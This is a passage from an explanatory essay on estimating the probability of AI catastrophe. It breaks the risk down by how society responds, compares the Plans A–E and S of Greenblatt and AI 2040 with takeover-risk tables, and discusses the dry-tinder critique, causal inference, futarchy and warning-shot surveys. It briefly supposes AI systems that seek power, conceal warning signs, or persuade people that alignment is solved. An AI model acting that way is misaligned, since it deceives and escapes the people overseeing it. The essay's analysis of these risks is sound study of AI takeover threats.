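The argument for a low r is that many things have to go right and there may be little time. Only 5 percent of the CFR's respondents thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Respondents considered a US–China agreement the most likely route to binding international rules, which the CFR called "a dim prospect". Companies and governments also have strong reasons to keep developing AI. If small teams will soon be able to build superintelligence in secret, as the commenter expected, limits on large data centres would no longer be enough, however well inspectors enforced them.

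A low r also fits the history of nuclear weapons, where serious limits came long after the danger was obvious. Kokotajlo and his co-authors worked hard to make Plan A plausible, but they put the chance of it or something like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent.

McCluskey is more hopeful. He thinks increasingly alarming events are roughly on track to scare governments into an agreement like Plan A, though he has low confidence in this because the situation is so unusual. Politicians don't yet take the idea very seriously, but opinion is changing so fast that he thinks their current views are a poor guide to next year's. He also expects AI to make enforcement easier over time, so an agreement that starts weak could become more stable. Reliable lie detection would help most, and he gives it about a 70 percent chance of arriving in time.

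McCluskey's argument bears mainly on whether leaders recognise the danger and want to act, and less on the later steps. He expects trouble over Plan A's limits on robots, because he sees no obvious way to balance American and Chinese interests, and he thinks the US government will dislike sharing research that helps it stay ahead. He suggests leaving the robot limits out of the main deal for a year or two, which might make agreement easier.

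The case for a low r seems stronger if the standard is a verified US–China agreement that lasts a decade. Even frightened leaders would have to settle terms with a rival, and the forecasts give little reason to expect that by 2030. A higher r is easier to defend if the standard allows several kinds of response and more time, but the extra time helps only if AI development is slow enough for a later response to work. McCluskey thinks political decisions will improve on roughly Plan A's schedule, which would be barely in time.

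## Grading responses instead of sorting them into right and wrong

Suppose the United States makes its AI companies spend a year on safety before they build superintelligence, but never reaches an agreement with China. That response fails Nadia's standard, which requires licences in both countries and mutual inspections, although it would probably lower the risk. The two-case formula combines the risk under this response with the risk under every other response that falls short, giving one average for failure. A forecaster can show the response's effect separately by sorting responses into more than two levels.

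Let q₁ to qₙ be the probabilities that society's response ends up at each of n levels, and h₁ to hₙ the risk of catastrophe at each. Then:

**p(doom) = h₁q₁ + h₂q₂ + … + hₙqₙ**

As before, every possible response must belong to exactly one level. With two levels, this is the formula with f, s and r.

### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt grades responses by how much political will exists and how much time it buys for safety work. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, the most demanding, and 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. Suppose Nadia accepts those two figures. The other three risks in the table and all the probabilities are invented for this example.

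| Plan | What happens | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work | 4% | 7% | 0.3 points |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work | 8% | 15% | 1.2 points |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | 28% | 30% | 8.4 points |
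| D | A small team inside a company that is barely interested does what it can | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| E | Almost nobody tries | 20% | 75% | 15 points |

Her overall estimate is the sum of the last column, about 45 percent. She can still turn the table into a two-case estimate, with the same total, by choosing which responses count as adequate. If only Plan A does, r is 4 percent, s is 7 percent and f is about 46 percent. If Plans B and C count too, r rises to 40 percent, s to 25 percent and f to 58 percent. Both conditional risks rise because Plans B and C are more dangerous than Plan A but safer than Plans D and E.

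Greenblatt concluded that effort should go mainly to Plans C and D, although Plan A is by far the safest. This can make sense on Nadia's numbers. Removing all the remaining risk from Plan A would lower her total by only 0.3 points, because she thinks Plan A is very unlikely. Cutting the risk under Plan D from 50 to 40 percent would lower it by four points, and the same ten-point cut under Plan C would lower it by 2.8. Employees and leaders of AI companies, whose role Greenblatt emphasises, are best placed to make such cuts. A few of them could improve how a company tests its models without first persuading two governments to act.

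The case is weaker for someone who can change which plan happens. Moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers Nadia's total by two points, but moving them from Plan D to Plan A lowers it by 4.3. A diplomat with a real chance of bringing about an agreement should therefore work on Plan A even if it remains unlikely. Plan E has almost no safety work to improve, so Greenblatt thinks the priority there is building political will.

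### The deal in *AI 2040*

Greenblatt is also one of the six writers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which labels its plans with a similar set of letters. Its Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?*, Ryuta Hamamoto's 2026 guide for business readers, describes how the deal develops.

In 2029 the American president proposes cooperation and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops for about a year. Companies can keep running existing models for customers, on hardware fitted with devices that reveal any new training. Most other countries join before the end of the year.

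Training resumes in 2030, but companies have to publish nearly all their research, including how they train each model. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would help outsiders spot dangerous practices and let companies in many countries catch up, so that no single project gained an overwhelming lead. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries pause again and use those systems for alignment research. In 2040, they begin moving carefully towards superintelligence.

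The plan also needs a way to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal fails, which its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could disable the other's new data centres remotely. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would then presumably destroy the chips to stop the rival from using them, and Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on each other's territory.

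*AI 2040* compares this deal with four broad alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme, by cyberattack or force, and uses the longer lead to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading American company gives up part of its lead, and the C+ variant adds domestic regulation. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and devote at least 1 percent of their resources to safety. Plan S ("shut it all down") halts frontier AI progress for at least several years.

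### Adding up the plans

Eli Lifland, another of the writers, estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under each plan except S. The risks in the table are 100 percent minus his figures. The next column shows the range of probabilities that five of the writers, including Lifland, gave for each plan happening, as Hamamoto reports them. The last two columns use an illustrative probability from within each range.

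| Plan | Lifland's takeover risk | Writers' odds | Illustrative probability | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 28% | 3–15% | 10% | 2.8 points |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 8–15% | 10% | 5 points |
| C+: domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% | 15% | 8.3 points |
| C: spend part of the lead | 60% | 10–20% | 15% | 9 points |
| D: race | 75% | 25–50% | 35% | 26.3 points |
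| Anything else, including S | Not given | Not given | 15% | Unknown |

The first five rows add up to about 51 percent. The last row could add 0 to 15 points, so the total lies between 51 and 66 percent. If the risk in that row is 40 percent, the total is about 57 percent, and the average risk across everything except Plan A is about 61 percent. That average is the failure risk in a two-case estimate where only Plan A is adequate. This failure risk depends partly on politics, so moving 20 points of probability from Plan D to C+ would lower it by more than four points, even if nobody had learned anything about alignment.

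Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than Lifland about most of the plans. He puts the risk of takeover at 90 percent if companies race and at roughly 70 percent in the scenario's version of Plan C. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host reported that Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered that of Plan D from 30 to 20. If the risk is 15 percent under Plan A and 90 percent under Plan D, those plans add 2.7 and 18 percentage points to the overall risk of takeover. If the remaining 62 percent of futures are all as dangerous as Plan C, they add another 43 points, for a total of about 64 percent.

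Neither total is anyone's forecast, because the numbers that go into them don't quite fit together:

- Kokotajlo's 15 percent is for "total catastrophe" under Plan A, while the other risks are for takeover. The writers' individual estimates of takeover under Plan A run from 19 to 30 percent, although a total catastrophe should be at least as likely as a takeover if it includes one. He may have had a better-run version of the plan in mind.
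- Lifland assumes that governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. Kokotajlo thinks it about as likely as not that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so in many of the futures he expects, a plan that began in 2029 would start too late.
- The 5 to 20 percent that 80,000 Hours reported is higher than the range in the table. It covers Plan A "or something like it", and that broader wording and Kokotajlo's later increase may explain the gap.

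The first mismatch has little effect on the total. If Kokotajlo's risk under Plan A were 28 percent instead of 15, his illustrative total would rise by only 2.3 points. Which outcomes count as catastrophe matters far more. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. The other 30 points cover futures in which AI stays under control but things still go badly or only moderately well, for example because a small group uses it to seize power. For Plan D the figures are 25 and 10 percent. Someone who counts a permanent dictatorship as doom needs to use a higher risk figure in every row.

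Greenblatt's 7 percent doesn't belong in this table either, because it is the risk under his own Plan A, not the Plan A in *AI 2040*. The two schemes use the same letters for different plans, so a forecaster can't copy a risk from one into the other. Greenblatt's Plan A has ten years of safety work, whereas Lifland expects the *AI 2040* deal to stretch the period from automated coding to AI capable of taking over to about six years. Greenblatt was also one of the five who gave odds for *AI 2040*, and he presumably put the takeover risk under its Plan A at 19 percent or more.

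### Would either government sign?

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario explained why a deal was good for China but not why China's leaders would want it. Plan A would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer, but it would reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Another reader replied that the leaders' alternative was worse, because China is far behind in computing power and a race would probably end with an American superintelligence that could remove them from power. That answer works only if the leaders think superintelligence is coming. The same reader thought that they, like the American government, still treated AI as an ordinary economic and military technology.

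A commenter on the announcement argued that most American politicians see AI and China as separate problems, and that a government frightened enough to seek a treaty would probably seize the AI companies first. *AI 2040* doesn't include seizing the companies among its main options.

Another participant argued that even if both governments fear AI, each has a reason to cheat after signing, because it can gain an advantage by building a system slightly more powerful than the agreement allows. More fear would make them agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. Someone else answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when it isn't in their interest. That's true, but Plan A relies more on inspectors than on trust that countries will do so.

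These objections concern how likely Plan A is, which its writers already consider unlikely, and don't change the risk if it happens. They also suggest where to look for smaller improvements. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he half regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should probably regulate its own companies first, which would be easier and might make a deal more likely. It would also slow China down, because Chinese companies build on American progress. In August his group suggested several ways to do this, such as requiring companies to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, or letting only models at least nine months old automate AI research. By Lifland's estimates, moving ten points of probability from Plan D to C+ lowers the total risk by two points, even without a deal with China.

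### If only a shutdown is enough

Soares and Yudkowsky's institute hopes for a global ban, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a halt is the most credible way to avoid extinction. On this view, the risk stays near its maximum until people stop building more capable systems, rather than falling steadily from Plan D to Plan A.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 95 percent under Plans A to D and at 30 percent under Plan S. Moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A then leaves the total risk unchanged, while moving them from Plan D to Plan S lowers it by 6.5 points. On Lifland's figures, the move from D to A lowers the total by 4.7 points. So people who agree completely about politics could still disagree about which agreement to support.

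Critics who prefer Plan S doubt that people can safely build AI as capable as the best human experts, which Plan A allows by 2035. Dozens of companies would have to apply the best available safety methods correctly for years. If 30 companies each had a 1 percent chance of a serious lapse every year, the chance of at least one lapse in five years would be 78 percent, though a single lapse might not do great harm. Regulators would also have to tell sound safety arguments from unsound ones, which nobody has much practice doing. A rule against training new systems is simpler, so officials who don't understand AI would be less likely to get it wrong.

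*AI 2040* says that Plan S might be better than its own Plan A. It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to break down within a decade or so. Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance that an international slowdown or pause dissolves or loses much of its effect within five years. If Plan A lasts three years, researchers will have had three years of help from improving AI systems and will have studied systems closer to the dangerous ones. They would get much less out of three years of Plan S. Lifland also guesses that a shutdown would be less stable than Plan A, since better AI could help countries verify a deal, though he isn't confident.

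Plan A can turn into something like Plan S if necessary. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the 2035 pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. That is a good answer to the fear that the plan commits everyone to superintelligence in 2040. But extending the pause doesn't help if the danger arrives before the pause begins, or if a misaligned system persuades people that they have solved alignment.

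### When a deal collapses

A response can also leave the world in more danger than no response would. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, argues this in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures to study the fire.

Plan A holds back new algorithms from about 2030 but lets computing power grow as chips accumulate, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then fails, countries will race with all those chips. Davidson uses an estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country could also start using all the published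 algorithms that the deal had banned, and many more companies and countries would have the means to try.

The speed-up is uncertain. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his group's guess was closer to threefold for each tenfold increase, which would lengthen the two weeks to about five and the day to nearly four days. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips can't shorten every step. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt went, more chips won't shorten the wait. Both points make Davidson's shortest times less likely, but even five weeks would leave governments little time to react.

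How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. The table compares two imaginary forecasters who both give the deal a 40 percent chance of collapsing.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if there is never a deal | 10% | 75% |
| Risk if the deal holds | 3% | 15% |
| Risk if the deal collapses | 40% | 95% |
| Average risk once there is a deal | 17.8% | 47% |

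The optimist should oppose the deal, because it raises the risk from 10 to nearly 18 percent. It would help only if the chance of collapse were below about 19 percent. The pessimist should support it unless that chance is above 75 percent. Davidson similarly argues that a faster race can hardly make things worse if catastrophe is already 99 percent likely, but can do a lot of damage if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who expects agreements to fail should therefore give "signed and then collapsed" its own level in the formula, with its own risk.

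The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction to solve this problem. Forethought's article gives reasons to doubt that it would work in time. Inspectors would have to notice cheating within days, even if the cheat had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for ways to deceive them. The other country would then have to destroy the chips before the cheat could defend them or copy the new AI system somewhere else.

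Davidson worries most that the victim would choose not to act. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and race. Under the plan, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much after the destruction, because the older chips that each side keeps in storage are mostly American. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, has already lobbied successfully against limits on its exports, and resistance to wrecking an economy would be far stronger. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, though that would require a lot of trust in AI.

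Davidson leans towards starting the other way round, by freezing the supply of chips and slowly improving the algorithms. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. One drawback is that a secret project can steal a better algorithm much more easily than it can steal a data centre. AI that grows more capable through better algorithms may also be harder to understand than AI that uses more chips. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he still supports the basic idea of a slowdown.

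A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further by dismantling the chip industry. If a deal failed after that, rebuilding the factories and their suppliers might take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate again. One of the plan's writers replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would give little advantage in Plan A, might be enough to get far ahead in a world with almost no chips.

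### Responses without separate levels

Governments can also respond by degrees, for instance by spending more or less money. Let x be the amount of effort, h(x) the risk at that amount, and g(x) the probability density of x, which describes how likely each amount is. The sum then becomes an integral:

**p(doom) = ∫ h(x) g(x) dx**

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives an economic reason to expect that a large x would be worthwhile. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk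 of roughly 0.3 percent.

The right amount to spend depends on how much risk the spending removes. In most of the cases Jones modeled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even with no value placed on future generations. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of the results, gives 5.9 percent of GDP if the measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

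Jones's model is about how much society should spend, so it needs something like h(x), the effect of effort on risk. It doesn't supply g(x), because it doesn't forecast how much governments will spend. Jones also defines catastrophe more broadly than takeover. The definition includes people using AI to kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered virus, as Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford's business school.

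A forecaster who has both functions still shouldn't just look up the risk at the expected level of spending. Suppose the risk is 40 percent with no spending. No amount of money can remove 10 of those points, and each 1 percent of GDP spent halves what is left of the other 30. The chances of spending 0, 1, 2 and 3 percent of GDP are 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent.

| Spending (share of GDP) | Probability | Risk | Contribution to total |
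|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1% | 30% | 25% | 7.5 points |
| 2% | 15% | 17.5% | 2.6 points |
| 3% | 5% | 13.8% | 0.7 points |

The total risk is about 31 percent. Expected spending is 0.75 percent of GDP, and the risk at that level is about 28 percent. Using expected spending alone underestimates the risk because the first dollars reduce it the most, so futures with no spending raise the total more than futures with generous spending lower it.

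## Why the factors depend on each other

Estimating the three numbers in the formula separately and then combining them can give the wrong total, because some facts about AI affect both how dangerous it is and how people respond.

The difficulty of alignment is one such fact. As the commenter on Christiano's list pointed out, a harder problem needs a larger and more precise intervention, so r falls as f rises. This link is strongest when "adequate" means "enough to prevent the catastrophe". Under a fixed standard, such as licences and inspections by 2030, the extra difficulty raises the residual risk instead.

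Visible danger pushes r up, because governments are more likely to act after AI systems have hurt people or resisted control. These events are more likely if alignment is hard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters expected warning events to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policy and society have less time to adapt. Faster progress can therefore raise f and lower r at the same time.

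### An easy problem or a hard one

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and nobody knows which in advance. Suppose also that a hard problem would cause frightening incidents, which would make society three times as likely to respond.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Failure risk | 10% | 90% |
| Residual risk | 2% | 40% |
| Response probability | 20% | 60% |

In 1,000 worlds like this, the numbers work out as follows.

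| Kind of world | Worlds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a response | 100 | 2 |
| Easy, without one | 400 | 40 |
| Hard, with a response | 300 | 120 |
| Hard, without one | 200 | 180 |

Of the 1,000 worlds, 342 end in catastrophe, so p(doom) is 34.2 percent. Catastrophe occurs in 122 of the 400 worlds where society responds (30.5 percent) and in 220 of the 600 where it doesn't (36.7 percent). The gap is only about six percentage points, so responding appears to help very little.

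A response cuts the risk from 10 to 2 percent if the problem is easy and from 90 to 40 percent if it is hard. If society responded in all 1,000 worlds, 210 would end in catastrophe, compared with 500 if it responded in none. Responding therefore lowers the risk by 29 points on average. The six-point gap understates this effect because three quarters of the worlds with a response are hard, compared with one third of the worlds without.

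The total can also be wrong. Averaged over easy and hard worlds, f is 50 percent, s is 21 percent and r is 40 percent. Putting those averages into the formula gives 38.4 percent, about four points too high. This is because responses are concentrated in hard worlds, where they do the most good, but the calculation assumes they are equally common in both. The formula gives the correct total, 34.2 percent, if f is the 36.7 percent risk in worlds without a response and s is the 30.5 percent risk in worlds with one.

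The size of the error has a simple expression. Writing E for the average over easy and hard worlds,

**p(doom) = E[f] − E[r] × E[f − s] − Cov(r, f − s)**

The last term is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.042, the difference between 38.4 and 34.2 percent. It would be zero if a response lowered the risk by the same number of percentage points in easy and hard worlds. The simple averages would then give the right total even though r and f were linked.

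If the other link is stronger, the errors reverse. Suppose the response probability is 60 percent when the problem is easy and 20 percent when it is hard, because a hard problem requires too much of governments. The total probability of catastrophe rises to 42.6 percent. Catastrophe follows 11.5 percent of responses and 63.3 percent of failures to respond. This gap of 52 points makes a response look nearly twice as useful as it is. A strong enough reaction to danger can even make a good policy look harmful. If the response probability is 10 percent in easy worlds and 80 percent in hard ones, catastrophe follows 36 percent of responses and only 25 percent of failures.

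### What a policy achieves

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that AI has a clear risk without action, which raised a question about causes. Policymakers need to know what a proposed measure would cause, and it is unclear how a p(doom) accounts for that. Asteroids are simpler because people don't influence where they go.

Even with asteroids, a record of past responses could mislead. Suppose space agencies track 1,000 asteroids, and ten are on course to hit the Earth. The agencies send missions to nine of the ten and deflect six. Three of the nine asteroids targeted by missions still hit the Earth, compared with one of the other 991. These rates make the missions look disastrous, although they prevented six impacts. A fair assessment would compare the three impacts with the nine that would have happened without the missions.

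That question is harder to ask about AI because people build it. A forecaster has to imagine the same developers and technology with a different response from society.

Statisticians write P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone makes B happen, as distinct from the ordinary conditional probability P(A | B). In the easy-or-hard example, P(doom | response) is 30.5 percent and P(doom | do(response)) is 21 percent. Without a response, the corresponding figures are 36.7 and 50 percent. The formula for the overall estimate uses the 36.7 percent figure, while working out what a policy would achieve requires the 50 percent figure. Anyone who publishes a failure risk should therefore say which kind it is.

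Surveys seldom separate the risk if policy fails from the chance that society responds well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a million-year collapse of civilisation by 2100, and how that chance would change if certain things happened by 2030. The table gives the concerned group's median answers. The researchers calculated the last column from participants' other answers.

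| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause on AI development for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| The US adopts at least five of a list of 12 AI policies | 36% | 18% | 27.8% |
| The US and China join a body that promotes AI safety standards | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% |

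Participants who gave these figures were probably picturing the kind of world in which governments agree on a six-month pause and enforce it, and such governments would probably take many other measures too. If the figures reflected the effect of the pause alone, they would mean that a six-month pause more than halves the risk for the rest of the century.

Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered this way, so they don't claim to know whether participants thought any event would be good or bad in itself. In their example, a law regulating AI might reduce the risk, but its passage by 2030 could also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for legislators to act. A forecaster could therefore raise their p(doom) on hearing that a law they supported had passed.

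### Betting on decisions

The same problem affects conditional prediction markets, in which bets count only if a given event happens and traders otherwise get their money back. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using them to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. A government considering an AI treaty could run one market on the number of serious AI accidents if it signs and another on the number if it doesn't, then choose the option with the lower forecast.

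In the 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that conditional prediction markets estimate P(A | B) when a decision needs P(A | do(B)). Suppose Tesla's board is thinking of firing Elon Musk, and traders expect a lower share price if it does. They may think that a falling share price would get him fired, or that firing him would reveal that the board's chair wanted to hurt him in other ways too. Neither would show that firing him hurts the company. Similarly, a market on nuclear war if President Trump imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine would reflect what else he might do if he were inclined to impose one. In a market on AI risk, signing a treaty might be evidence that leaders had seen something terrifying.

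Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) had already compared such markets with observational studies. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, for example, mostly because they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke.

A promise by the decision-maker to obey the market doesn't help. Dynomight imagines a market on two coins. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that this is heads. Coin A is the slightly better choice, but a sensible trader pays more for B. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If they find out that it always lands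 heads, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay $1.

Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B well above A until then, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the early prices were badly biased but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. He says he has discussed it since 1999 and that it arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. He suggests letting people with the decision-makers' information trade, and announcing the timing just before the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can run a market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option.

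These remedies could work well for a company board that meets on a known date, but they suit an AI treaty less well. Negotiations can last for years, and the people who know most may be officials with secret intelligence, whom a government would be unlikely to let bet on the treaty. Dynomight asked whether prices would converge in general on the causal probability. Hanson replied that they would converge on whichever estimate won bets, and that this was the one to use. His reply leaves the dispute open for cases where the decision itself reveals something traders didn't know. Markets also can't price extinction directly, since nobody would be left to collect winnings, so they would have to use a substitute such as accidents.

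Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided people treat their prices with the same caution as observational statistics.

### Tossing a coin, or asking a better question

Hanson notes that random decisions would also solve the problem. If a coin toss decided whether society responded in each of the 1,000 worlds above, about half the worlds with a response would be easy and half hard. Catastrophe would occur in about 21 percent of the worlds with a response and 50 percent of those without one, so comparing the two rates would show the true effect.

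No government will decide at random whether to sign a treaty, but regulators could randomise smaller measures. If they had enough inspectors for only half of a country's AI companies, they could choose which ones to inspect by lottery and later compare the accident rates of the two groups. That would show whether inspections prevent accidents, but not how much they reduce the risk of extinction.

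Another option is to randomise only occasionally. A decision-maker might toss a coin in one case out of 20 and let bets count only in those cases. Traders would then have a reason to estimate the causal effect. But the decision-maker would do the opposite of what seems best in one case out of 40, and traders would usually tie up their money in bets that end up not counting.

For AI catastrophe, it is more practical to ask forecasters a causal question. They could estimate the risk if a lottery had forced governments to adopt a policy, with everything before then unchanged. They could also estimate f and s separately for an easy and a hard problem, then weight the answers by how likely each kind of problem is, regardless of how likely society is to respond to it. In the example, the risk if society is made to respond is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 40, or 21 percent. This second method works only if the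 categories capture everything that affects both the danger and the response. If the speed of AI progress also affects both, the forecaster needs at least four cases instead of two.

At a workshop on AI policy, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had teams of technical experts, policy experts and forecasters estimate how likely a policy response was with and without an earlier event, such as a warning shot. The teams also estimated how likely a more dangerous development was with and without that response. The first set of estimates shows how much a forecaster expects danger to provoke action, which a single value of r does not show. Questions of the second kind still need to be worded to ask about the effect of the response, because worlds with a response may differ from worlds without one in other ways.

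### Does a warning shot raise or lower p(doom)?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to forecast whether there would be "escalating warning shots" by 2030. To meet the definition, AI would first have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years, it would then have to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. Participants gave a quick forecast, and later a more careful one on almost the same question.

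| Group | Time spent | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | About 10 minutes | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| Concerned | About an hour | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
| Sceptics | About 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| Sceptics | About an hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

In the careful forecast, the concerned group thought catastrophe less likely if the disasters happened, and the sceptics thought it 13 times as likely. But in their quick answers, the concerned group had thought the disasters made catastrophe more likely. Perhaps the extra time led them to think about how governments would react. The change may also be chance, since a couple of people changing their minds can move the median of a group of 11. When the researchers resampled their data to see how much the sample mattered, they couldn't reliably rank many of their questions by how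 informative they were.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked about a different kind of event, in which AI systems in some country take away many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030. Keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election would count. Five experts who were worried about AI gave this event a 37 percent chance on average. They thought it would make human extinction 1.9 times as likely, which would raise the wider expert group's average estimate of extinction from 17 percent to about 32 percent.

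Eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, thought on average that the same event would multiply the risk by 13. Almost all of this increase came from one forecaster, who went from 0.1 to 10 percent, while the other seven hardly changed their estimates on average. McCaslin and colleagues are reluctant to draw confident conclusions about differences between the groups from such small samples.

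Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Conditional Trees*, was surprised by the experts' answer. A warning shot suggests that AI is dangerous, but it could also lead politicians and companies to take the danger seriously, and he didn't think it was obvious which effect was larger. The researchers replied that this kind of event might not provoke a useful reaction, or might be especially hard to recover from. That seems plausible, since people who have lost their vote or their savings are less able to demand a response. The researchers added that the result might also just reflect which few experts happened to get the question. A general difference in outlook is a less likely explanation, because the two studies shared many concerned participants.

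Both of Aldred's effects fit into the easy-or-hard example. Suppose a warning shot happens in one sixth of easy worlds and five sixths of hard ones, and society responds 70 percent of the time after a warning shot and 10 percent of the time without one. Society then responds in 20 percent of easy worlds and 60 percent of hard ones, the same as before. The table shows how three people with different views of alignment should react.

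| Chance that alignment is hard | p(doom) beforehand | After a warning shot | If none comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% | 47% | 22% |
| 95% | 57% | 54% | 69% |

All three agree that the warning shot makes people safer. It cuts the risk from 85 to 55 percent if alignment is hard, and from 9 to 4 percent if alignment is easy. The first two still become more worried, because they also learn that alignment is probably harder than they thought. The third was already almost sure that alignment is hard, and mainly learns that governments are now likely to act. This may partly explain why the sceptics' careful estimates rose while the concerned group's fell.

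Aldred also noted that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at not giving warnings. If so, warning shots are weaker evidence that alignment is hard, and their absence is less reassuring.

An event can raise p(doom) even if it includes a response to the danger. Five experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study thought extinction would be 1.4 times as likely if, by 2050, developers had tried to disable an expensive AI system because it was seeking power. Presumably the experts were worried that developers had built a system they needed to disable, and didn't think disabling it would be a mistake.

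### Forecasts that change the response

Publishing a p(doom) can also change r. Astronomers might put the risk from an asteroid close to zero because they expect a mission to deflect it. If governments cancelled the mission because of that forecast, the forecast would become false.

Suppose the failure risk is 80 percent, the residual risk is 10 percent, and public alarm makes the probability of a response equal to the p(doom) that a trusted forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 80 percent, a response becomes so likely that the real risk falls to 24 percent. If they then publish 24 percent, a response becomes less likely and the risk rises to 63 percent. The only estimate that stays accurate after people read it is about 47 percent. No such estimate exists if governments always respond to a figure of 50 percent or more and never to a lower one, because the real risk is then 10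 percent after any high estimate and 80 percent after any low one.

Something similar happened on a much smaller scale during Rosenberg and colleagues' project. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three gave society's reaction to the danger as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because of a shift in public opinion that had culminated in a public statement by leading figures. Another went from 21 to 18 percent after thinking harder about regulation, which they had largely left out of their original estimate. Warnings about AI had thus made some of the participants less worried. If governments had relaxed because of the lower forecasts, these participants would have lost their reason for lowering them.

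Publishing f and s separately avoids much of this problem. An estimate of 80 percent for f can frighten every government into acting and still be correct, because f is the risk if they don't act. But a published estimate of s can change the response it predicts. If the United States and China would each sign a treaty only if they expected the other to keep it, a widely trusted forecast that the treaty will fail could stop them from signing.

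## How evidence changes each factor

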